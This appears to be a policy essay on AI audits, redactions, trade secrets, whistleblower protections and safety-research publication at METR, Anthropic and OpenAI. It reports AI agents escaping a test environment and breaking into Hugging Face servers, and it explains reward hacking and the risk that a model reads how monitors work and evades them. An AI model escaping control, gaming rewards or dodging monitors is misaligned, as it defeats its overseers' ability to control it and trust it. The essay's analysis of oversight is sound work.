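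These disclosures show readers where they must trust METR, but not whether METR is right. Outsiders can compare some of its estimates with the scores of Anthropic's released models, but not the 80%, which is a judgement about causes inside the company. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. A second expert who saw the same evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion without either expert having made a mistake.

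Anthropic limited what METR could examine as well as what it could publish. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could tell the public this, but it had no finding to report. Dropping a check can hide more than redacting its result, because the auditor never learns the result either.

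### The public and private risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. METR could compare the public and private versions of the August 2026 report, which gives us a rare chance to see what a company left out.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", according to Brinsa.

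The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. The trade secret argument for leaving it out is weak. A competitor learns almost nothing useful from the news that Anthropic might have passed a factor of 2, but a reader learns a good deal about how close the company is to a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

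In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

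METR could find the error in the survey because it had more than the published summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic had instead summarised internal tests and monitoring without publishing them, and METR did not review whether it was right to exclude them. Readers can tell from a redaction that something is missing, but not from an omission of this kind, so a rule that covers only redactions could encourage companies to leave more out of the first draft.

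### The case for letting companies redact

If auditors could publish whatever they saw, companies would show them less. METR's pilot partly supports this. The four companies kept the right to redact, and they gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than it had in its earlier work. We do not know how much they would have shared without the right to redact, but a developer that fears publication can easily refuse an interview or withhold a dataset.

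In the model of a firm's choice, a confidential audit reduces a secret's value much less than publication would, because publication would let competitors start copying at once. In the base case, a secret that earns 100 a year is worth about 667. If an auditor's access raises the yearly risk of losing the secret from 5% to 6%, its value falls to 625, a loss of about 6%. If inventions become obsolete at 50% a year, the same extra risk reduces the value from about 154 to 152. These numbers are illustrative, but they may help explain why a company might accept an auditor it trusts and still insist on redactions.

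That trust depends on the auditor's security. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality, and limits the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by code names. Even so, METR's list of updates records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with deep access to several frontier developers would be an attractive target for a company or government that wanted all their secrets at once.

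Anthropic's argument about copying also applies to safety. If better training methods let competitors build more capable models sooner, publishing them could make AI development harder to control, even if it helps outsiders check the audit. This argument is stronger for details that a competitor could use directly than for a rough measure of progress that reveals no method. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of information Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

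### What readers must take on trust

Readers of a redacted audit have to rely on the auditor's judgement, which is easier to accept in a field with settled methods. Accountants, for example, share known standards, and one accountant can repeat another's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI has not reached that stage. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but they may have trained the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement.

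This objection would remain even if every auditor were completely independent. Researchers find mistakes in new methods by looking at the evidence and trying other explanations. In METR's assessment, different analysis choices changed the estimated acceleration from 1.1 to 2.9, and readers know this only because METR could publish that part of its work. They can't see whether the redacted measures would vary as much.

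The auditors also depend on the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

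Some evidence points the other way. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also has a policy on conflicts of interest. During the assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. It also published conclusions Anthropic might not have liked, including that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold.

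METR's need for access is harder to address than an evaluator's need for money, because a donor can replace Anthropic's funding but only Anthropic can grant access to Anthropic. METR acknowledged in the November assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it may still want to keep a valuable one. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators makes this conflict of interest more serious, because an evaluator that Anthropic pays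 might also need its approval to publish.

### Which remedies would help?

The easiest remedy is a rule that evaluators may always disclose redactions. METR's agreement for the November assessment let it say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is similar. If METR hadn't been free to say this, readers might have assumed that it had published all its evidence. The rule would work better if it also covered questions that a company removed from the audit, requests it refused, and evaluators who left early. Disclosing redactions in a report doesn't help if the report is never published, and METR's pilot allowed companies to leave silently.

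Disclosure alone does not stop a company from redacting too much, so Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But much of the evidence that embarrasses a developer is also confidential. Suppose Apollo found that a particular reward in training had taught a model to hide its mistakes. The reward would be part of the training recipe, so OpenAI could honestly call it a trade secret, and Apollo would have to argue about whether OpenAI mainly wanted to protect the secret or hide the finding. A person with knowledge of earlier audits told Reuters that information about risk often overlaps with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

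A better limit might require the company to remove only the part that would help a competitor. In this example, Apollo could say, without giving the formula, that a training reward had encouraged concealment. It could also publish a range instead of an exact figure, as the EU's code of practice does for model size. This approach would not have worked for all of METR's evidence, because METR found some redactions hard to describe at all.

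The rule on staff interviews needs a separate limit. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in checking what employees say before Apollo publishes it, because employees can be mistaken. But an employee may know about a decision that nobody wrote down, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm the account, Apollo can report only the refusal. It would help if OpenAI had to give a reason for refusing, and if Apollo could publish the account as disputed when it revealed no secret. The negotiators also discussed having company employees observe the evaluators, which would make matters worse because staff might say less with a colleague in the room.

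Redactions could also expire. With annual rates of 10% for discounting, 5% for discovery and 50% for obsolescence, about 27% of a secret's value comes from the period after two years, and about 14% from the period after three. A developer would therefore lose much less by publishing the redacted evidence after three years than by publishing it immediately. The evidence would come too late to guide decisions about that model, but outsiders could learn whether the auditor had judged well. Expiry suits estimates of past progress better than security weaknesses, which may persist for longer.

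Barring evaluators from moving between competitors addresses leaks, not redactions. A rule that no individual may work inside two laboratories at once seems reasonable, and METR's internal barriers already serve a similar purpose. Barring whole organisations would make audits weaker, because few organisations have the necessary expertise, and an evaluator that has seen several companies can recognise when one is doing something unusual. By late November, METR had a team at Anthropic and an agreement to assess OpenAI, so such a rule would have forced it to choose between them. A long ban on joining a competitor after an audit might also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

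A neutral arbiter could settle disputes between a company and its auditor over redactions. Anthropic has used METR in a role close to this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read text that had been removed from the public version and examined Anthropic's reasons for removing it. But METR could only comment, and in the November assessment it was a party to the dispute because the redactions were in its own report. A neutral arbiter would need to see the secret, understand its commercial value, and have the power to order publication.

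Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports. The trust had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same article describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from a risk report. Claude, Anthropic's model, had read about the incident, rated it as important, and suggested that the company could publish it in some form. Claude is not a neutral judge of what Anthropic should keep secret, but its answer suggests that partial disclosure was possible.

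A legislature could instead read the evidence in confidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

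Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Trade secret law also distinguishes between publication and confidential disclosure. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR without losing its secrets, and a confidential copy would help a competitor only if it leaked. The company might reasonably ask how a committee of politicians would protect the document, but White did not raise that concern in the letter.

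## What does secrecy do to whistleblowing?

An auditor sees only what a company agrees to show. Employees can know much more, because they train the models, run the tests and hear why managers made a decision. When Anthropic dropped METR's planned check on how the company divided its computing power, METR had nothing to report on the subject, but some of Anthropic's staff presumably knew how it was divided. The rules that protect the company's secrets largely determine whether an employee can safely pass on such knowledge.

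### How protecting secrets silences staff

The easiest way to meet trade secret law's requirement of reasonable secrecy measures is to make everyone sign a confidentiality agreement. In November 2025, a federal appeals court revived an insurance company's lawsuit against insiders who had allegedly taken its software to a competitor. National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit. Confidentiality Agreements Are Sufficient to Plead ‘Reasonable Measures’ Under DTSA* (2025) explains that a signed confidentiality clause alone was enough for the claim to survive the first stage of the case. A company that doesn't ask for a confidentiality agreement may find it much harder to sue.

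Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) usually cover more than trade secrets. Hrdy and Seaman studied agreements disclosed in federal trade secret cases and write that these almost always cover any information the employer gave the employee in confidence. Companies have little reason to draft them narrowly, since nobody knows in advance which information will prove valuable. An employee who sees a model give dangerous advice in a test might therefore break a contract by describing the result, even if no competitor could profit from it. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites an estimate that NDAs bind about 57% of American employees.

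Limits on access have a different effect, because when a company shows a test result only to the people who need it, fewer employees can notice that something is wrong, and each may know too little to judge how serious it is. The company can also trace a report to a regulator more easily if, for example, only 12 people could open the file it came from.

Companies also have a reason to punish leaks that they might prefer to forgive. If a company takes no action against an employee who shared confidential information for a good cause, a competitor later accused of stealing the same information could argue that the company never took secrecy seriously.

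Patents would do little to loosen these restrictions, because warnings about danger usually concern test results, incidents and management decisions, which patents don't normally disclose. Weaker patents would matter more at companies that had relied on them, such as the small software firms that wrote more about NDAs after *Alice*.

### An immunity for confidential reports

Until 2016, American trade secret law had no clear exception for whistleblowers. Courts sometimes excused an employee who had disclosed a secret in the public interest, depending on what the information was, how the employee had obtained it and why they disclosed it. Companies increasingly sued whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking NDAs, according to the law professor Peter Menell's *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Menell quotes a study of 230 corporate frauds, which concluded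 that the surprise was "that some [employees] talk at all", rather than that most stay silent.

*Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) proposed letting employees disclose trade secrets to trusted intermediaries such as government officials and attorneys. Officials face penalties for revealing trade secrets without permission, and attorneys owe their clients confidentiality, so an employee can give either of them evidence of a crime without giving it to a competitor. Congress based a section of the Defend Trade Secrets Act on an early draft of the article.

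That section is now Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It protects an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law if the disclosure meets three conditions:

1. The individual tells a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or an attorney.
2. The individual does so in confidence.
3. The only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

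The word "suspected" matters because an employee rarely has enough evidence to be certain. The immunity also covers a secret disclosed in a court document filed under seal, meaning the public cannot read it. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can share the secret with an attorney and use it in the case, again under seal.

Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations, in any contract that governs an employee's or contractor's use of confidential information. The penalty for not doing so is mild. Under the U.S. Code, the employer can still sue an employee who did not receive the notice, but it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from them.

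The section does not prohibit an employer from firing the whistleblower. It mentions retaliation lawsuits but does not create a right to bring one, so an employee who wants to sue for retaliation must rely on another law. It also does not excuse other illegal acts, such as breaking into a computer system to get the evidence.

### The immunity in court

A court first applied the immunity in December 2016, in a way that alarmed Menell. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, had taken boxes of documents from the office and given them to his lawyer, who said they might be evidence in government inquiries into Unum's business practices. Unum sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it was not yet clear what Loftus had taken or what he planned to do with it. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court,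 destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission.

In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Menell objected that the judge had treated the immunity as an ordinary defence, when it is supposed to spare employees from having to fight a lawsuit at all. If a company can get past the immunity just by questioning an employee's motives, the cost of a lawsuit may keep other employees silent. Menell thinks that once an employee swears that the disclosure was confidential and had a permitted purpose, the company should have to produce concrete evidence otherwise.

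Later decisions were more favorable to employees. In 2018, a Pennsylvania judge dismissed a drug company's claim against Wendy Christian, a former employee who had given more than 22,000 pages to lawyers during a discrimination case. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) explains that the judge could see the purpose of the disclosure from Christian's lawsuit. Loftus had not filed a lawsuit. The immunity may therefore be hardest to establish for people who want legal advice before deciding whether to report.

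In *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), a federal judge in Ohio applied the immunity before the whistleblower had filed any lawsuit. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped audit the energy company FirstEnergy. After prosecutors charged a leading Ohio politician in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a US financial regulator. The companies alleged that Pircio took 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him.

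The companies argued that Pircio might have had other motives, and that the immunity covered disclosing the files but not taking them. The judge rejected both arguments. Impure motives would not matter, because the companies had no evidence that Pircio had shown the files to anyone except the lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. The judge also reasoned that it would make little sense to let whistleblowers disclose information but punish them for acquiring it. An earlier case was different, the judge said, because the people in it had allegedly also used the secrets to compete with their owner.

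Like an embedded evaluator, Pircio worked for an outside firm, had signed a confidentiality agreement and saw a client's internal records. The decision suggests that an evaluator who found evidence of a crime at a frontier developer could take it to a regulator, even if the agreement on redactions barred publishing it. But the ruling came from a single trial court, and other judges do not have to follow it.

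It also left open whether employees are protected from claims that they broke an NDA, since the immunity covers liability under "trade secret law" and an NDA is a contract. The judge dismissed Clearsulting's contract claim only where it depended on the federal statutes, and left the rest for a state court. Mondaq's *Whistleblowers and Trade Secrets* advises employers that they can still consider suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement. They would have to prove that the disclosure harmed them, and courts increasingly excuse employees who took the information to support a whistleblower claim. Menell had intended the exception to assure employees that consulting a lawyer would not break their NDA, but Congress did not write that into the text.

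### When the danger breaks no law

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can explain how to make a virus more contagious. Managers decide to release the model with safeguards the researcher considers weak. If no law forbids the release, the researcher has no violation to report, so the immunity does not apply.

A lawyer may be able to find a legal violation to report. If the company told customers or investors that its safeguards were strong, for example, it may have misled them. New AI laws also help indirectly. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. An employee who reports this to an official in confidence should qualify for the federal immunity. A transparency law can therefore protect whistleblowers even if it has no provisions about them.

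The immunity also depends on who receives the disclosure. It does not cover telling METR or Apollo, whose staff are neither government officials nor acting as the employee's attorney. The phrase "federal, state, or local" appears to exclude foreign authorities, such as the European Commission's AI Office. An employee who tells a journalist has no immunity, even if the company has clearly committed a crime.

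Menell's reasoning supports excluding journalists, who usually want to publish what they learn. It is a weaker reason to exclude evaluators, because they also promise confidentiality and may understand a technical warning better than an official would. But an official's duty of confidence comes from the law, while an evaluator's promise is normally a contract with the developer, who can end the relationship. Congress could approve certain evaluators and impose a legal duty of confidence on them, but they would still have no power to make the company act.

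### Do NDAs keep people quiet?

Employees might ignore their NDAs, or stay silent for other reasons, such as loyalty or fear of losing their jobs. Economists have tested whether NDAs make a difference by studying laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped companies from using NDAs to hide illegal conduct at work. The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which revealed how companies used the agreements to conceal sexual harassment.

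Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They compared reviews before and after the laws, and looked for larger changes in industries that use more NDAs. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main results:

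| Measure | Change after the laws |
|---|---|
| Average rating of employers | −6% |
| Mentions of harassment | +24% |
| Length of the "Cons" part of a review | +8% |
| Length of the "Pros" part | No change |
| Advice to management | +6% |

A 6% fall would take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Most of the drop came from companies that already had low ratings, which suggests the reviews had become more accurate, not just angrier. Reviewers also hid less about who they were. An earlier version of the research, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), found that workers also made more complaints to federal agencies.

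Complaints to the authorities are closer to what a worried AI researcher might do. Cheng, Li and Yang's *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* compares workplaces in states that had restricted NDAs with workplaces elsewhere. After the restrictions, whistleblowers prompted significantly more inspections by the federal workplace safety agency.

However, the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, according to Sockin and colleagues, so some employees may have spoken because they were less afraid of being fired. Hostead and colleagues note that journalists and activists drew attention to NDAs when the laws passed, which could have encouraged people to speak regardless of what their contracts said. Broad NDAs may also hide less than public reviews suggest, because employees can still warn each other by word of mouth, as *Non Disclosure Agreement and the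 Market for Talent* points out.

The results are therefore good evidence that the legal rules affect whether people speak, but weaker evidence about the effect of NDAs alone. They also come from ordinary workplaces. Writing an anonymous review takes a few minutes, while an engineer who reports a frontier developer may risk a career and valuable shares. Unlike someone who reports harassment, the engineer may also have to reveal technical secrets to explain the danger.

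### OpenAI's departure agreements

In May 2024, after OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and a safety leader, Jan Leike, resigned, journalists revealed that the company asked departing employees to agree never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, said it had never taken anyone's shares away, and released most former employees from the agreements. *OpenAI Exodus* collects the reactions to the resignations and the agreements.

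Trade secret law gives little support to an agreement not to criticize a company. A company needs an NDA to protect its secrets, but a ban on criticism also covers opinions and facts that are already public. OpenAI could drop its ban without giving up any secrets, and it kept its confidentiality rules.

In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for more whistleblower protection. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They wanted to be free to warn the public, regulators and independent expert organisations, but accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate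 because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a familiar pattern in which technology companies gradually withdraw support from their safety teams and idealistic employees then speak out.

OpenAI had also dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that spring. He said that he had warned the board about weak security, and that the company later accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* cautions that this was only his side. A similar disagreement arose two years later.

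### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. About a month after the report, OpenAI dismissed both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team.

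OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the recipients as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

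The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports most of the details:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which he heard only verbally | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |
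| Balesni | None reported | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety first |

Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced AI. The three also denied telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to monitor.

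OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The public statements therefore don't establish what information the researchers shared, who received it, which rule they broke, or whether OpenAI had tolerated similar behaviour from others. The researchers thought they had followed the company's normal practice. If they are right, OpenAI may have enforced its rules selectively, but they could also have misjudged what the practice allowed. OpenAI's silence doesn't settle the matter, since the company may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees.

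OpenAI did not need to prove a breach to dismiss them, because American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblowers' immunity from trade secret law would not have saved their jobs, and it does not cover disclosures to METR. Korbak would not have needed that immunity if OpenAI had authorised him to share the information, but an employee may learn the limits of an authorisation only after exceeding them.

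The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but embedded evaluators still depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. If employees think talking to METR could get them fired, they may say less, and METR would have no redaction to show that something had been withheld.

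### What newer laws protect

Legislators have begun to protect AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 and a bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, both cover reports of some dangers even when no other law has been broken. The European Union has instead extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Status in late 2026 |
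|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The company, national authorities or EU bodies; the public in some cases | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
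| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or managers | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees for these reports or using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To qualify for these protections, an employee who saw AI agents break into another company's servers would have to argue that this could lead to harm on that scale, or that the developer had broken SB 53 itself.

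These provisions may not cover the person who notices the problem. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety could find evidence of a danger by accident and would not be protected. Contractors are not protected either. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but only if they reasonably suspect that someone has broken the law.

The European rules cover many more people, but the report must concern a breach. A developer that ignores a serious danger may be in breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Workers can disclose trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal the breach. They can go public only if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The rules would probably do little for an engineer employed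 in San Francisco, because European countries enforce them through their own employment laws.

Senator Charles Grassley, who co-sponsored the 2016 immunity, introduced the federal bill. It would fill much of the gap in that immunity by protecting people who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law. Employees could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and could not sign these rights away in an NDA. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, when its current term ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

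Neither American measure protects a report to an evaluator such as METR. Both let employees report to a government, which may need their information when a company will not answer questions. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. An OpenAI employee who knew about the other incidents and suspected that the company had broken the law could describe them to the attorney general in confidence, and the federal immunity would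 cover any trade secrets they disclosed.

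## Will developers still publish safety methods and let outsiders study their models?

Auditors and whistleblowers can reveal information that a developer would rather keep private. Developers also share some safety knowledge voluntarily, by publishing research and letting outsiders experiment on their models. How much they share depends on what they gain from it and how much it helps their competitors.

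### Why give a safety method away?

A serious accident at one AI company could hurt all of them, because customers and governments might turn against the whole industry. A developer can therefore gain when its competitors use its safety methods. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of a serious accident, and any accident costs each of the five 100. One of them discovers a method that halves a developer's chance of an accident. If it uses the method alone, it saves 1 a year on average. If it publishes the method and the other four adopt it, it saves another 4. It gains by publishing unless that would cost it more than 4 a year in lost business.

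Publishing also improves a company's reputation, lets outside researchers find flaws in its methods and helps it hire people who want to publish. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 because getting papers approved had become too difficult. As Carlini (2025) understood it in *Career Update*, Anthropic's policy is to keep work on better models and products private but publish safety research, because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". Carlini admitted to receiving some special treatment, so other researchers may not have the same freedom.

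That policy is hard to apply when a method makes a model both safer and more capable. OpenAI's method of training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

A newer example from Google DeepMind addresses reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing its task properly. A model asked to write a program might first write tests that are too easy, then a bad program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both steps when the program passes, so the model learns to write easy tests. DeepMind's method, MONA, scores each step separately. An overseer judges how useful the tests look, and the program's later success does not affect that score. The model then has no reason to write easy tests, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick. The drawback is that the overseer may reject a brilliant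 step it doesn't understand.

Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's research on the safety of advanced AI, guessed in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that MONA would also make current models more capable, because it gives a model feedback on which of its steps were good. The MONA paper did not test this. If Shah is right, DeepMind gave its competitors a way to make their models more capable as well as safer when it published the method.

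Other safety methods reveal less about how to build a powerful model:

| Kind of method | What competitors could learn about building better models | Other risks of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Little from the method, though results can show where a model is strong | Tests of weapons knowledge may contain dangerous information, and models may train on published questions |
| Monitoring | Little | Attackers, or a model that has read the paper, may learn how to avoid the monitor |
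| Safety training | Possibly a lot, because it is part of the training recipe | Attackers may learn which kinds of behaviour the training missed |
| Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations | Little if the developer demonstrates them on an open model | Attackers may use them to find and remove safeguards |

According to Shah, people working on safety used to want more safety research in the training data so that models could help with that research. Now many would rather filter it out, partly so that a model with bad goals would not know in detail how its developer plans to catch it. A developer that filters out the research can still publish it, although a model that can search the web may find it.

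### Would patents encourage publication?

With a patent, a developer could publish a safety method and still stop competitors from using it, but it would then lose the benefit of their having fewer accidents. It could license the method instead, but a fee might also discourage them. In the example above, a competitor that adopts the method saves only 1 a year from its own lower risk. If running the method costs 0.8 a year in computing power, the competitor will adopt it if the licence is free but won't pay more than 0.2 a year for one. The inventor could collect at most 0.2 a year from each of the four competitors, or 0.8 in total, and would lose 1 a year for each one that refused.

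A patent owner can avoid this problem by licensing the method for free. Volvo patented the three-point seat belt and let other carmakers use it without charge. A free licence can still exclude companies that sue the owner, but such exceptions may worry the companies the owner wants to help. OpenAI's promise to use its patents only for defence does not cover anyone who harms OpenAI, so a competitor might not want to rely on it when building a safety system.

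Defensive publication is simpler. The developer publishes the method without applying for a patent, which prevents anyone else from patenting the same thing. Competitors need no licence, although someone could still patent an improvement. OpenAI's publication of its work on human feedback had this effect, whether or not OpenAI intended it. The developer gives up a patent it might have used to countersue if accused of infringement, but it could rarely have enforced a patent on a training or monitoring method.

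Defensive publication is also faster than waiting for the patent office to publish an application. With methods becoming obsolete at a rate of 50% a year, there is a 53% chance that something better will replace the method during the 18-month wait. A developer can avoid the delay by releasing a paper as soon as it has filed, but other researchers can then get most of what they need from the paper.

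Developers hold some patents on safety methods. OpenAI's small portfolio includes a group of six patents and applications on training, scaling and safety. Anthropic and the other members of the patent-sharing group SAIL are allowed to use one another's patents on training methods, which should include methods of safety training. But developers published a great deal of safety research before they owned these patents, so weaker patents are unlikely to make them stop publishing it.

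### How much safety research do developers publish?

Safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 (1.5% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though one of the 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. These figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and 2026. Over that period, Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51.

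Most of the growth came from researchers outside the companies and organisations that specialise in AI safety, so the field could keep growing even if frontier developers published less. The count also leaves out reports, blog posts and non-conference papers, which make up a large part of safety research. The omission probably matters most for Anthropic, which publishes much of its work on its own websites.

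Counting what companies publish on their websites has different problems. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, classified 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic and seemed to be rising at the other two. But a reader pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which had many more safety posts. Another reader objected that frontier developers rarely publish research that would make their best models more capable. A company's safety share could therefore rise because it was withholding more of its other work.

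Neither count measures how useful the papers are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that other researchers cited the safety and reliability work of each of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, more often than that of any of six leading American universities. The companies' fame may explain some of this, but they can also run experiments on models that nobody else has. If they stopped publishing, the loss would be larger than their share of papers suggests.

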